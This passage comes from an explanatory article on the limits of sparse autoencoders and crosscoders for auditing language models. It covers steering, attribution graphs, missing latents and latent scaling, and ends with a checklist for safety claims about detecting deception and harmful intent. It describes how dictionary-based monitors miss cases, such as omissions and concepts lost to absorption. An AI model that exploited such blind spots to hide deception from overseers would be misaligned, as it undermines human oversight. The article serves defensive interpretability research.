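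The reconstruction error can also preserve a concept. When researchers edit a latent, they usually add back the reconstruction error (the original activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction) after the edit. This avoids damaging the model in other ways, but it restores everything the dictionary failed to represent.

The result also depends on which effect the researcher measures. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* predicts the effects of latents from the weights of a model and its dictionary, then tests the predictions by setting individual latents to zero. Removing a latent that strongly favours particular output words typically changed the score of its main word by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a similar latent without such a link.

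Other latents influence attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. Removing a latent that strongly directs a token's attention changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable latent. A researcher who looked only at such a latent's effect on the next word could miss much of what it does. The experiments didn't test for absorption or splitting.

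### Why failed steering is weak evidence

Steering tests a concept by making a latent stronger. On AxBench, prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. But if steering with one latent fails, the model may still have another direction that would work.

Steering results depend heavily on how researchers choose the latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), closed most of the gap to the baselines by selecting latents for their influence on the model's output. The inputs that activated a latent were a poor guide to how well it would steer.

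Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) obtained somewhat different results in *Steering LLMs?*, where they matched Gemma Scope latents to topics that users had assigned to Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the best-matching latents came close to the LoRA baseline in several subject areas but did worse than prompting. Filtering latents by their influence on the output helped only modestly. They kept only the 50 best matches in each subject area, so the results show that some latents steer well, but not that every topic an auditor might choose has a good latent.

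Their matching score also penalized false alarms about 1,000 times as heavily as misses, so it favoured latents that are rarely wrong when they fire, even if they miss many cases. Such a latent could be excellent for steering but a poor monitor.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives a reason to test groups of latents. It found that the usual statistical rankings missed latents whose directions were close to a probe's direction, even though these latents steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. The paper interprets them as pieces of a split concept, which is plausible, but similar steering effects don't prove that the latents came from splitting.

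### When a small circuit seems to explain the behaviour

Circuit tracing often represents a model's computation as an attribution graph, which links each active latent to the latents it influences in later layers. Researchers can also use the graph to predict the effect of changing a latent, by multiplying the size of the change by slopes measured beforehand.

Absorption can make such a graph look too specific. A circuit for spelling "short" might contain the latent for the word but no latent for "starts with S". A reader could conclude that the model has memorized this word's spelling and has no general concept of first letters. Composition can make two separate steps look like one. These are reasonable inferences from how absorption and composition work, but researchers haven't measured how often either failure distorts published circuits.

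TopK dictionaries have a separate, well-documented problem. Suppose only the two highest-scoring latents can be active, and three latents score 5, 3 and 2.9. A change in an earlier layer lowers the second score to 2.8. The graph predicts a small drop from 3 to 2.8, but the third latent now ranks above the second, so the second falls to zero and the third jumps from zero to 2.9.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for about three quarters or more of the total squared change. They accounted for only 5% in a pair of ReLU dictionaries, where latents don't compete to be active.

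Li then corrected the graph by selecting the top latents again after each predicted change. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the typical error in the predicted latent values from 74% to 12% of the true change. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how interventions would affect the model's behaviour in a test of whether the model would choose the correct verb form. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the original graph and 0.237 for predicting no effect.

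This happened because latents that switch on or off make the reconstruction change more than the activation does. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test kept that error fixed. Accurate predictions about latents are therefore not enough to validate a circuit. Researchers have to run the intervention in the model and measure its effect on the behaviour. In Li's timing tests, rerunning the affected part of the model for a few dozen interventions was also faster than calculating the corrected graph.

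Circuits also depend on the training run. Li rewrote graphs from one dictionary in terms of another that differed only in its random seed. The rewritten graphs preserved 85% of the original (measured by squared size) when they could use every latent in the second dictionary, but only 47% when they could use just the active ones. Most of the missing part involved latents that fell just short of activating. A second dictionary might therefore produce a different list of latents for much the same computation.

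### When no latent for a concept exists

The study of harmful intent shows why a missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the information. An auditor who searched only for a good latent might have concluded that the model didn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

A latent can also be missing by chance, because dictionaries trained on the same data learn partly different latents. A rare concept may have a latent only in a wider dictionary.

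A successful probe doesn't settle whether a model has a concept either, because it can detect information that the model never uses. To claim that a model lacks a concept, a researcher should at least show that well-trained probes fail at several layers and that the model fails at tasks requiring the concept. Even then, it is more accurate to report finding no sign of the concept than to say the model doesn't have it.

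### When fine-tuning seems to create a concept

Auditors can also use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the activations of both the original and fine-tuned models, to find what fine-tuning has added. Each latent has one activation value shared by both models but a separate decoder vector for each. If the vector for the original model has length zero, the latent's concept seems to be new.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the original Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. Their first crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which for a latent with value f is

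$$f\,\big(\lVert d_{base}\rVert + \lVert d_{chat}\rVert\big)$$

Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with strength 1. One shared latent with two directions of length one has a penalty of 2, and so do two separate latents, one for each model, with a penalty of 1 each. The loss is therefore the same, but with separate latents the concept appears to be new in the chat model. The researchers call this latent decoupling. It resembles splitting, except that the concept is split between models rather than special cases.

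A concept can also seem new because it is weaker in the original model. In a simplified calculation, let b be its strength there, ℓ the length of its direction, λ the weight of the penalty and 1 the latent's value. The part of the loss that depends on ℓ is

$$(b-\ell)^2 + \lambda\,\ell$$

The loss is lowest when ℓ = b − λ/2, or when ℓ = 0 if b is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 0.2 in the original model gets a direction of length zero. The concept is still in the activation, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

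To detect both problems, they introduced latent scaling. They take a latent's contribution to the chat model and find the multiplier β that makes it fit the original model's activations best:

$$\beta_{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f(x_i)\,d_{chat} - h_{base}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here h_base is the original model's activation. The same calculation for the chat model gives β_chat, and the test uses the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near zero suggests the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it fits both models equally well. Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction and on the error shows which problem is responsible.

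The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, and most failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems because it doesn't penalize the lengths of the directions, and because a shared latent uses one active slot instead of the two that separate latents would use.

A causal test supported the distinction. The researchers added sets of latents to the original model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidates that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions at the start of a response, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the important candidates, but ranking them by the lengths of their directions did not.

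Even a good crosscoder misses part of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of that difference as the latents did. If a latent for deception, for example, appears only in the fine-tuned model, Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether fine-tuning created the concept or changed when the model uses a concept it already had.

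### Using dictionaries for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative results don't undermine the main use of dictionaries. In tests such as AxBench, the researcher names a concept in advance and checks how well a method detects or produces it. Probes and prompts are well suited to this task. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, such as when studying what makes some headlines more popular than others. The researcher can use the dictionary to find candidate concepts, then test them with other methods.

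Several of the studies with negative results contain examples of this use. While preparing data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for punctuation that seemed to distinguish AI-written text from human text. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

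These discoveries didn't require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. A dictionary may mainly be more convenient, since it already has thousands of described latents that a researcher can look through.

Google DeepMind's team reached a similar practical conclusion. It deprioritised basic SAE research in 2025 but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour, and it saw some promise in using them to audit models. It was more optimistic about linear probes than SAEs for monitoring unsafe behaviour with little compute.

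A dictionary's failures do less harm when it is used for discovery, because later tests can reject a false lead. Suppose an audit finds 30 suspicious latents and other methods confirm that four reflect real problems. Those four findings stand, even if the other 26 latents were misleading. But the audit hasn't shown that there are only four problems. Absorption, conflation and dead latents can keep a concept off the list, and later tests won't catch a problem that nobody thought to test for. Peng and colleagues therefore offer a good defence of using dictionaries to find problems, but not to show that a model is safe.

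### A checklist for a safety claim

1. **State the claim precisely.** Name the behaviour, the kinds of case it includes, the model and layer, and the threshold at which the latent counts as active.
2. **Train a linear probe as a baseline.** Use the same labelled examples, and test both the probe and the latent on new sources, languages and jailbreaks. If the probe catches cases that the latent misses, the latent's silence isn't evidence that the behaviour is absent.
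3. **Test groups of latents.** Choose them with labelled examples rather than descriptions, and include those whose directions are close to the probe's. Measure the false alarms of the whole group as well as its recall.
4. **Sort the misses by kind.** Calculate recall for each kind, then for the mix expected in real use and for the worst plausible mix. In the invented example, this would replace "95% recall" with "no detection of omissions".
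5. **Repeat the analysis with a second dictionary.** Use a different seed and preferably a different width or training objective. Disagreement shows that the conclusion depends on the dictionary, but agreement doesn't prove the conclusion.
6. **Run a causal test on the model's behaviour.** Remove the group of latents, then separately remove the probe's direction from the activation. Compare both with removing a random direction of similar strength. For a circuit, run the interventions it predicts on new examples.
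7. **For a comparison between models, apply latent scaling.** Do this before describing any concept as new, and check how much of the behavioural difference lies in the reconstruction error.
8. **Limit the conclusion to what the tests covered.** "The monitor caught 950 of 1,000 deceptive answers and missed every omission" is a claim that others can check and use. "The model isn't deceptive" would need evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary.
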